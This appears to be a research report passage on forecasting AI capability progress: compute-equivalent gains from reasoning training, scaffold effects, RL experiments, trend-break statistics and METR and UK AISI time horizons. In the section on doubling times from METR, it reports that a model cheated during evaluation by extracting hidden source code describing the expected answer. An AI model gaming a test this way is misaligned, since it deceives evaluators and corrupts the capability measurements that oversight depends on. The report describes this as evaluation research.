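The compute-equivalent gain relies on an estimate of that kind. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) explains how to calculate the gain. Researchers take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with and without the technique. They then use other models that lack the technique to estimate how scores rise with training compute, and find C′, the compute at which a model without the technique would reach the higher score. The gain, k, is C′/C.

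Suppose that scores without the technique follow the S-shaped curve σ(a + c log₁₀ C). If z₀ and z₁ are the log-odds of the score before and after adding the technique, then

log₁₀ k = (z₁ − z₀) / c

Here c is the number of log-odds units that a tenfold increase in training compute adds to a score. Going from 50% to 73% is a rise of one unit. If c is 1, a technique that produces this rise has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If c is 0.5, it has the same effect as a hundredfold increase. A technique can therefore match a large increase in compute because it is powerful, or because extra training compute does little for that test.

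Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that had introduced each technique rather than running their own experiments. Those papers rarely covered enough models to fit a curve, so the researchers could often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Toolformer improved little or not at all on translation, so the gain there was about 1.

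Other estimates assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute between two measured points. One maths system scored 52%, and a version with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72%. A better way of training the component that checks answers added 8 points to the smaller system's score, or two fifths of the difference. The improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

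### Tools, prompts and scaffolds up to 2023

The survey appeared in December 2023, nine months before o1-preview, and covered five kinds of technique. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
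| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step working | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffold | An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | A trained checker picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data generation | A model trains on its own verified solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding test | 0.04% | Unchanged |

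Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

Davidson and colleagues trust these figures more as a group than individually. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. The larger model in a comparison may also have had too little training data for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and inflates the technique's estimated gain. The estimate for step-by-step prompting has this fault, and data from newer models gave a smaller gain. Some results are absurd. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, combined with a vote among many answers, had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on a hard maths test but 6 on an easier one.

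Gains from different techniques also don't simply multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for improvements to pretraining in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together achieved only a factor of 7.9. A forecaster who multiplied the rows of the table would probably overestimate the combined gain by an even larger factor.

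### The gain from reasoning training

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by the training compute of GPT-4o, on which o1 was probably based. The gain was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on the order of 10 on two sets of competition mathematics, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME exam. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

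Ho and Berg repeated the exercise with Anthropic's models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value again around 10. This pairing is a guess. So is the pairing for OpenAI's o3, which may have been built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a better base model, the estimates include that improvement in the effect of reasoning training.

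Another error has the opposite effect. Later GPT models had better pretraining algorithms as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and underestimates how much would be needed to match o1. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain, but consider them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some tests.

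Reasoning models hardly improved on some other tests, including a creative writing test and GeoBench, which asks a model to work out where someone took a photograph. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, they found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and an improvement of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They suspect that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, and they point out that benchmarks contain an unusually large share of such tasks.

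### Better training or longer answers

Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking", a long passage of working before the answer, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from the effect of extended thinking. On a logarithmic scale, training accounted for roughly half of the gain with extended thinking off, and turning it on accounted for the other half. For a total gain of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.2, because the two factors multiply.

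The division probably overstates the contribution of training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, so some of the half credited to training also came from longer answers. But older models gained little from writing at length, and the longer answers would have been of little use without the training. The division is therefore a better guide to where the improvement appears than to what caused it.

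A developer pays for the training once, but extended thinking adds to the cost of every answer. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, so an answer that cost 5 cents would cost between 50 cents and a dollar. That is a serious expense for a company with millions of users but a small one for an attacker who needs a single working method. A danger test with a tight limit on output could therefore miss about half of the improvement, and a forecast based on that test would set the crossing date too late.

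### From a multiplier to months

The faster compute grows and algorithms improve, the less time a given gain saves. The table shows how many months three gains would save: the central estimate for reasoning models, half of that estimate, and the top of the range for Claude.

| Assumed growth | Gain of 3.2 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows 4-fold a year | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
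| Training compute grows 5-fold a year | 9 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| Compute 4-fold and algorithms 3-fold | 6 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| Compute 5-fold and algorithms 3-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |

If compute alone grows fourfold or fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals 1.4 to 1.7 years of growth. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, combined growth is 12-fold or 15-fold a year, and the same gain equals less than a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite similar published estimates of 4.1-fold a year for the compute of notable models and 2.83-fold for the efficiency of pretraining algorithms.

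The shorter figure is better for a forecaster who extends a trend over time, because past scores already reflect both kinds of progress. But it is accurate only if reasoning training added to the usual improvement in algorithms and didn't replace any of it. At 2.83-fold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress produces a tenfold gain in about 27 months. If researchers had neglected pretraining algorithms for two years while they developed reasoning models, the lost progress would have cancelled most of the gain from reasoning training. The compute-equivalent gain measures only the size of an invention's effect. To find out whether progress sped up, a forecaster has to fit a trend to scores from before and after the invention.

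### Gains that grow with scale

A single multiplier is also accurate only if a technique helps small and large models equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. They trained models of up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and measured prediction error. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a high level of error and about 1/29 to reach a lower one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that the transformer was 77 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. They also estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels for switching from the LSTM to an early transformer recipe.

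The pattern follows from the shape of scaling laws. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−u) with the old method and C^(−v) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to

C^(v/u − 1)

If u and v are equal, the exponent is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale and the technique causes a level shift. If v is larger than u, the gain grows with compute and the technique causes a slope change.

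They estimate that two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the pretraining progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate depends on a long extrapolation from small models and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion about pretraining. Three improvements that work at any scale were together worth a factor of 3.5 in a model of 165 million parameters, while he estimates that the transformer is worth a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. A small trial of a new method can therefore give far too low an estimate of its eventual effect.

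These figures are also hard to reconcile with Ho and Berg's claim that the gain of about 10 from reasoning may exceed the gain from the transformer. The disagreement arises partly because prediction error and exam questions are different measures, and because the transformer's gain depends on the scale at which it is measured.

The best evidence on how the effect of reinforcement learning changes with scale comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. They repeated this for 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster as that amount increased. The same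 pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. If it holds for much larger models, reasoning training would have improved the models of 2020 less than it improved those of 2024.

The chess results also depended on how many attempts the researchers allowed. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first try. For the larger models, it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 tries, so they mostly gained reliability. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose steeply even with twelve attempts allowed, which suggests that its newer models could do things that earlier ones could hardly do at all.

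### The same model in different scaffolds

A scaffold can change a score as much as a new training method can. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The difference is 1.2 units of log-odds, about twice the rise in the best published score from 55% to 70%. Some of the difference came from extra inference compute and instructions written for this benchmark. The gap on Cybench was much smaller, probably because fewer people had tried to improve scores on it.

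That comparison uses the best entry from a public leaderboard, which exaggerates the effect of a typical change of scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looks at the whole SWE-bench leaderboard and reports that, among models entered with more than one scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst result was 15.6 points. Repeated entries of the same scaffold and model also differed, by a median of 5.4 points, so part of the larger gap is noise or unrecorded changes to the software.

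It is unclear whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results that range across scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers fewer scaffolds, all of them mature, and combines results from two models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test on questions that require web browsing and file reading. He registered his predictions in advance and tried three scaffolds on each of five models, with reasoning switched off. The gap between scaffolds was largest, at 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the test. A software fault had stopped many of its runs, and when Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap fell to 14 points. One of the scaffolds also had different tools.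 Even so, the results contradict his prediction that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold.

### Reinforcement learning with the scaffold held fixed

A fair comparison of training methods has to keep the scaffold the same, and two experiments from 2026 did so for agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. Each task required the model to change existing software or produce a result on a command line, and hidden tests determined the reward. They ran six outside benchmarks on the model before and after this training, using one scaffold for each benchmark.

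| Benchmark | Before | After | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 0.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.3 |

On the sixth, a revised version of Terminal-Bench 3, the score rose from zero to 7.6%. Measured in log-odds, the gain from the same training was about ten times as large on one test as on another. The two largest gains are the least certain, because the original model had solved only one task in each set. SWE-Marathon has just 20 tasks, and the number solved rose from one to five.

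The trained model took 24% to 35% fewer steps on the two benchmarks for which Mehta and colleagues report lengths, so the gains didn't come from longer attempts. Before training, its failed attempts at DeepSWE typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Since the benchmark gives no credit for an almost complete solution, a modest improvement in finishing the work produced a larger rise in the score.

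The three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has a commercial interest in their value. They ran each benchmark once, and two of the baseline scores came from other organisations. Earlier models in the Kimi series had already had reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so the experiment probably measures the benefit of additional agentic training rather than the benefit of introducing it.

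*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe et al., 2026) trained a small model, with four billion parameters, to gain administrator control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account. Each version of the model made ten attempts at each of 12 scenarios, with a limit of 20 rounds of action per attempt. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of attempts. Training it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. In log-odds, imitation added 1.7 units and reinforcement learning added 1.3. But imitation only works when there is a better model to copy, so a developer at the frontier can't rely on it in the same way.

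After training, the small model beat one almost eight times its size, which scored 80.8%. But the test was close to the training, since ten of the 12 scenarios belonged to families the model had practised, though with different details. All its remaining failures came from a family that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of training.

Reinforcement learning improved one model's scores much less on written cybersecurity questions than on general tests that require combining facts from several documents. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares an eight-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Its scores rose by 5.8 and 9.7 points (0.3 and 0.4 units of log-odds) on two cybersecurity benchmarks, and by 36 and 45 points on two of the general tests.

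### Why one multiplier is not enough

OpenAI's tests show how much a compute-equivalent gain can vary between dangerous capabilities. GPT-4.5 was a larger pretrained model than GPT-4o, so the difference between their scores on each test gives a crude estimate of c for that test. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o.

On SecureBio's virology questions, GPT-4o scored 41%, the larger GPT-4.5 scored 56% and the reasoning model o1 scored 59%. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 gained 0.61 units of log-odds and o1 gained 0.73, so o1's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(0.73/0.61), or about 16. On the professional capture-the-flag challenges, the same three models scored 1%, 2% and 13%. GPT-4.5 gained 0.70 units and o1 gained 2.69, which gives o1 a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 7,000.

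The second number should not go into a forecast. It depends on an estimate of c based on a rise from 1% to 2%, which is only one or two challenges, and a small error in c changes the result enormously. If GPT-4o had scored 1.5%, a difference of less than one challenge, the result would have been about 60 million. Davidson and colleagues had warned about estimates from so few data points. They had also warned that the gain has no meaning for agent tasks that a bare language model cannot attempt.

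The tenfold estimate for reasoning models comes from science and mathematics questions on which pretraining compute had a measurable effect. Converting it into a delay of 10 or 20 months makes sense for similar tests, but that delay could be far too short for a cyber threshold and too long for a biology threshold that depends on laboratory skill. A forecaster needs a separate estimate for each threshold, from models tested with the same scaffold, number of attempts and output limit.

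## Statistical tests for a break in the capability trend

Analysts test whether progress sped up around the time of the first reasoning models by comparing how well a straight line and a line with a bend fit scores over time.

### Fitting a bend and paying for it

The straight line is y = a + bt, where t is the date. The bent line has one more term:

y = a + bt + d · max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before the date τ, so the slope is b before τ and b + d after it. The analyst tries many values of τ, finds the best a, b and d for each, and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. The two pieces always meet at τ, so this model can represent a slope change but not a level shift, while two unconnected lines can represent both.

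A bent line never fits worse than a straight one, because setting d to zero gives the straight line back. Analysts therefore charge each model for its parameters. Two common scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, do this as follows:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With more than seven observations, BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does. Analysts can also compare the models in a backtest.

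Both criteria count τ as a single parameter. An analyst who searches thousands of dates has more chances to fit noise than a one-parameter penalty accounts for. The formulas also assume independent errors, which is doubtful for a series of record scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

### The bend in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It relaxed its usual rules to include older models with as few as three benchmark scores. This gave 149 models, from which it kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend.

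| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Adding a bend to the trend line lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. It also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

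The 17 points give decent but not overwhelming evidence of a break. A straight line through them accounts for about 94% of the variation, and adding the bend raises this to 96.5%. The slope before the break also depends on a few models from 2021 and 2022 whose scores are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's ECI, for example, has an interval from 104 to 122. When Epoch AI applied the method to METR's time horizons, it found a smaller acceleration (40%) and a later break (October 2024).

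A curve that steepens gradually might also have beaten the straight line, and this analysis did not include one.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made that comparison. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon and two new indexes. The first combines several mathematics tests, using an equation like the ECI's but fitting it to individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. The second uses WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

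Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant growth |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Allows a jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one break, whichever has the lower BIC | Allows one change at an unknown date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Growth speeds up very slowly |
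| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth speeds up by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Growth speeds up by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at the date t₀ |

None of the eight has to level off, as an S-shaped curve would.

Epoch AI compared the curves using an expanding window. It fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, predicted all the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main measure was the root-mean-square error over the six months after each window ended. Epoch AI chose this six-month period in advance, as a compromise between testing forecasts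 far enough ahead and working with data that covered a short time. It also calculated errors for the next model and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used every model that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one by holding the best score flat between releases and the other by drawing a line from each record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

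The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. But on each measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI checked how secure the rankings were by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and listing every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

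The study is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in one step. The split implies a new steady rate, while the quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that progress will keep accelerating. Their forecasts differ little over six months but a great deal over three years.

The split also relies on hindsight. OpenAI released its first two reasoning models on the same day, so nobody could have estimated a slope for such models until the next one appeared in December 2024. The split described the new trend well once it had begun, but this does not show that the method would have given advance warning.

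WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on settings like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break.

### Two lines by type of model

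In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines to models that had set a record for their type. The slope was 6 points a year for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 14 points a year for the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6. The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of growth at the older rate. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain would save a similar 10 or 11 months if compute and algorithms both kept improving at their usual pace, so two different methods give similar estimates of the initial jump's size.

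The new trend has remained linear. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, compared with the trend's value of 162.0. The score was within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of about 159 to 167 for the next record at that date.

The slopes of 6 and 14 are hard to compare because they mostly describe different periods. For simplicity, Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model. Eleven of the 13 reasoning records came after that date, and all ten non-reasoning records came on or before it. In the months when both types were setting records, the difference in pace was smaller. Non-reasoning records rose from 132.7 in late September 2024 to 137.6 in late February 2025, or about 11.5 points a year. That rate is very uncertain because it rests on so few models, but it suggests that the evidence is stronger for the jump than for the difference in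 slope.

### Doubling times from METR

METR's doubling times depend on where the series starts and on which tasks METR uses. METR calculated them on its original tasks and on the revised suite of January 2026:

| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the revision, because METR reused the old estimates for the oldest models instead of running them on the new tasks. For models since 2023, the 95% intervals were 129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 days on the revised one. These intervals overlap, so the later window and the new tasks each account for part of the fall from 196 to 131 days.

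The revision removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53. It lowered the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 minutes to 320. The doubling time implied by those two horizons fell from about 172 days to 151, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

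In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its model, which lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about a quarter of a doubling. A correction of the same size to the newest models in the January data would lengthen the 89-day figure by only a few days, much less than the effect of changing the tasks.

Doubling times estimated over short windows are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. A horizon that doubles three times in a year has a true doubling time of 122 days. An analyst who compares only the first and last models of that year will estimate 104 days if the last model's measured horizon is half a doubling too high, or 146 days if it is half a doubling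 too low.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty for the newest models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in summer 2026 and found that its measured horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. For models this strong, a point's position on the trend line depends as much on how evaluators score cheating as on the model's ability.

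### Doubling times for cyber tasks

UK AISI calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks, which is closer to a dangerous capability than most benchmarks in the ECI. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

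Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate predicted. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, UK AISI considered it unclear whether these results marked a new, faster trend. Two high scores are too few to distinguish a faster trend from a one-time jump.

UK AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the doubling time applies only within that limit and not to an attacker willing to use more tokens. UK AISI describes its exponential curve as an imperfect model rather than a prediction.

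The halving of the doubling time within three months reflects the method as much as it reflects AI progress. A few new models can greatly change the slope of a short series on a narrow set of tasks. Anyone who had used the November figure to forecast when AI would cross a capability threshold would have had to cut the remaining wait by about 40% in February.

### Why the fitted break comes too early

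Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the break in the ECI is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Even the upper end of the interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before the release. If this estimate is right, reasoning models cannot have started the acceleration.

But the bent line has no way to represent a jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the line can only approximate this by bending earlier. Epoch AI's two later lines show the size of the effect. They are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, so if both are extended backwards they meet after

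4.7 / 7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

or in early February 2024. A bend several months before o1-preview is what a jump at o1-preview would produce.

On the 17 record scores, two unconnected lines split at the release of o1-preview in September leave about 4% less squared error than the line that bends in April. Both models have four parameters, because the split date is fixed in advance. This difference is far too small to establish September as the right date, but it greatly weakens the argument for April.

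One data point may also have made the estimated date of the bend too early. The 17 records include Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list two versions of that model, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. If the 132.3 belongs to the September version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro among the records, and the best estimate for the bend moves to about the middle of May.

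The non-reasoning models provide a better argument for an earlier start. Their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, to GPT-4.5. Something seems to have begun speeding up progress among these models before September.

GPT-4 may account for much of this pattern. It was so far ahead of its predecessors that other developers needed about a year to match it. A trend that starts from an unusually strong model looks flat at first. GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Alternatively, developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on code and mathematics in models that did not write long chains of reasoning. In that case, the new training method began to have an effect before the first reasoning model made it visible. Benchmark scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

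### Several changes at once

Even a break in the same month that a new training method appeared would not identify its cause. Epoch AI notes that developers used more inference compute and more reinforcement learning, and began training models to write long chains of thought, all within the same few months. Agentic training followed soon after. Epoch AI therefore treats "reasoning" as a label for a group of related changes.

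The controlled comparisons support a large one-off gain from reasoning training, which fits the jump but does not explain the steeper slope. The slope may have steepened because developers kept increasing the amount of reinforcement learning from a very low base. *metr time horizons now 10x year* argues this and predicts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

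The ECI data to June 2026 show no slowing yet. However, the increase in reinforcement learning did not produce the sudden gains that some people expected. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours on the original suite. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

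If the steeper slope comes from a catch-up in reinforcement learning, it will end, and a forecaster who extends it for many years will set threshold-crossing dates too early. If developers can keep finding new kinds of tasks to train on, the steeper slope could last much longer.

### Mathematics and code

The three measures that showed an acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

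This objection matters more for forecasts of some dangerous capabilities than others. Many steps of a cyberattack have a clear test of success, and UK AISI's shorter doubling time suggests that cyber skills also accelerated. Helping a novice in a laboratory has no such test, and biology scores from before and after the change show a smaller gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. WeirdML shows that progress on a programming test does not necessarily accelerate either.

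Autonomous work falls somewhere in between. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. He reports that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of that trend predicts. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, and none of the data come from before reasoning models. But they are evidence against assuming that the faster slope on benchmarks applies equally to messy work.

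### Whether the scale stayed the same

All these tests assume that a one-point gain on the index represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has this property. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, he says, but not how much better. He argues that without equal units, a claim that progress is accelerating has no clear meaning.

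Epoch AI's trend line, for example, bends at about 129 points. If every interval below 129 were 1.85 times as long, the line would be straight and every model would keep its rank. The choice of benchmarks could have a similar effect. If the tests that separate older models mostly measure knowledge and those that separate newer ones mostly measure long reasoning, the top of the scale favours reasoning models and makes their progress look faster.

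The mathematics index partly addresses this, since it showed a break even though its subject stayed the same. But harder mathematics tests may need more reasoning than easier ones, so what the index measures could have shifted. METR's horizon has a natural unit, the time a person needs to complete a task. But METR's revision of its tasks changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and it is not obvious that going from one hour to two is as large a step in ability as going from one day to two.

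Comparing models by rank avoids the problem, because stretching the scale can't change their order. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's series passed it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. In December 2024, the lower end of o1's 90% interval was 140.9, above the upper end of 136.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model. So reasoning models were clearly ahead of others available at the same time, whatever the units. But stretching the scale can alter the change in slope, and a forecaster who extends the slope to a distant threshold is assuming the units are equal all the way up.

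### A possible second break in late 2025

The same questions have come up about Anthropic's recent models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

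METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. If so, a trend can break without a new training paradigm. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. It added that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

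According to thezvi, one could argue from released models alone that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress did not change. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Whether a break appears also depends on whose models are in the series. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that on Anthropic's index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. But when outside analysts converted its score to Epoch AI's scale (ECI) and compared it with models from every developer, it was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so part of its acceleration could be catching up. To forecast when any developer will cross a threshold, a forecaster needs the trend of the best models overall. The public ECI records to June 2026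 show no second bend in that trend. There could still be one among unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

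## Forecasts by people, checked against results

Curves fitted afterwards can show that progress sped up, but not whether anyone expected it. Several groups of forecasters recorded predictions while reasoning models were spreading, and many of those predictions can now be compared with results.

### A survey that o3 divided in two

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They asked what AI systems would score on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, how much revenue AI companies would earn, and how worried the American public would be.

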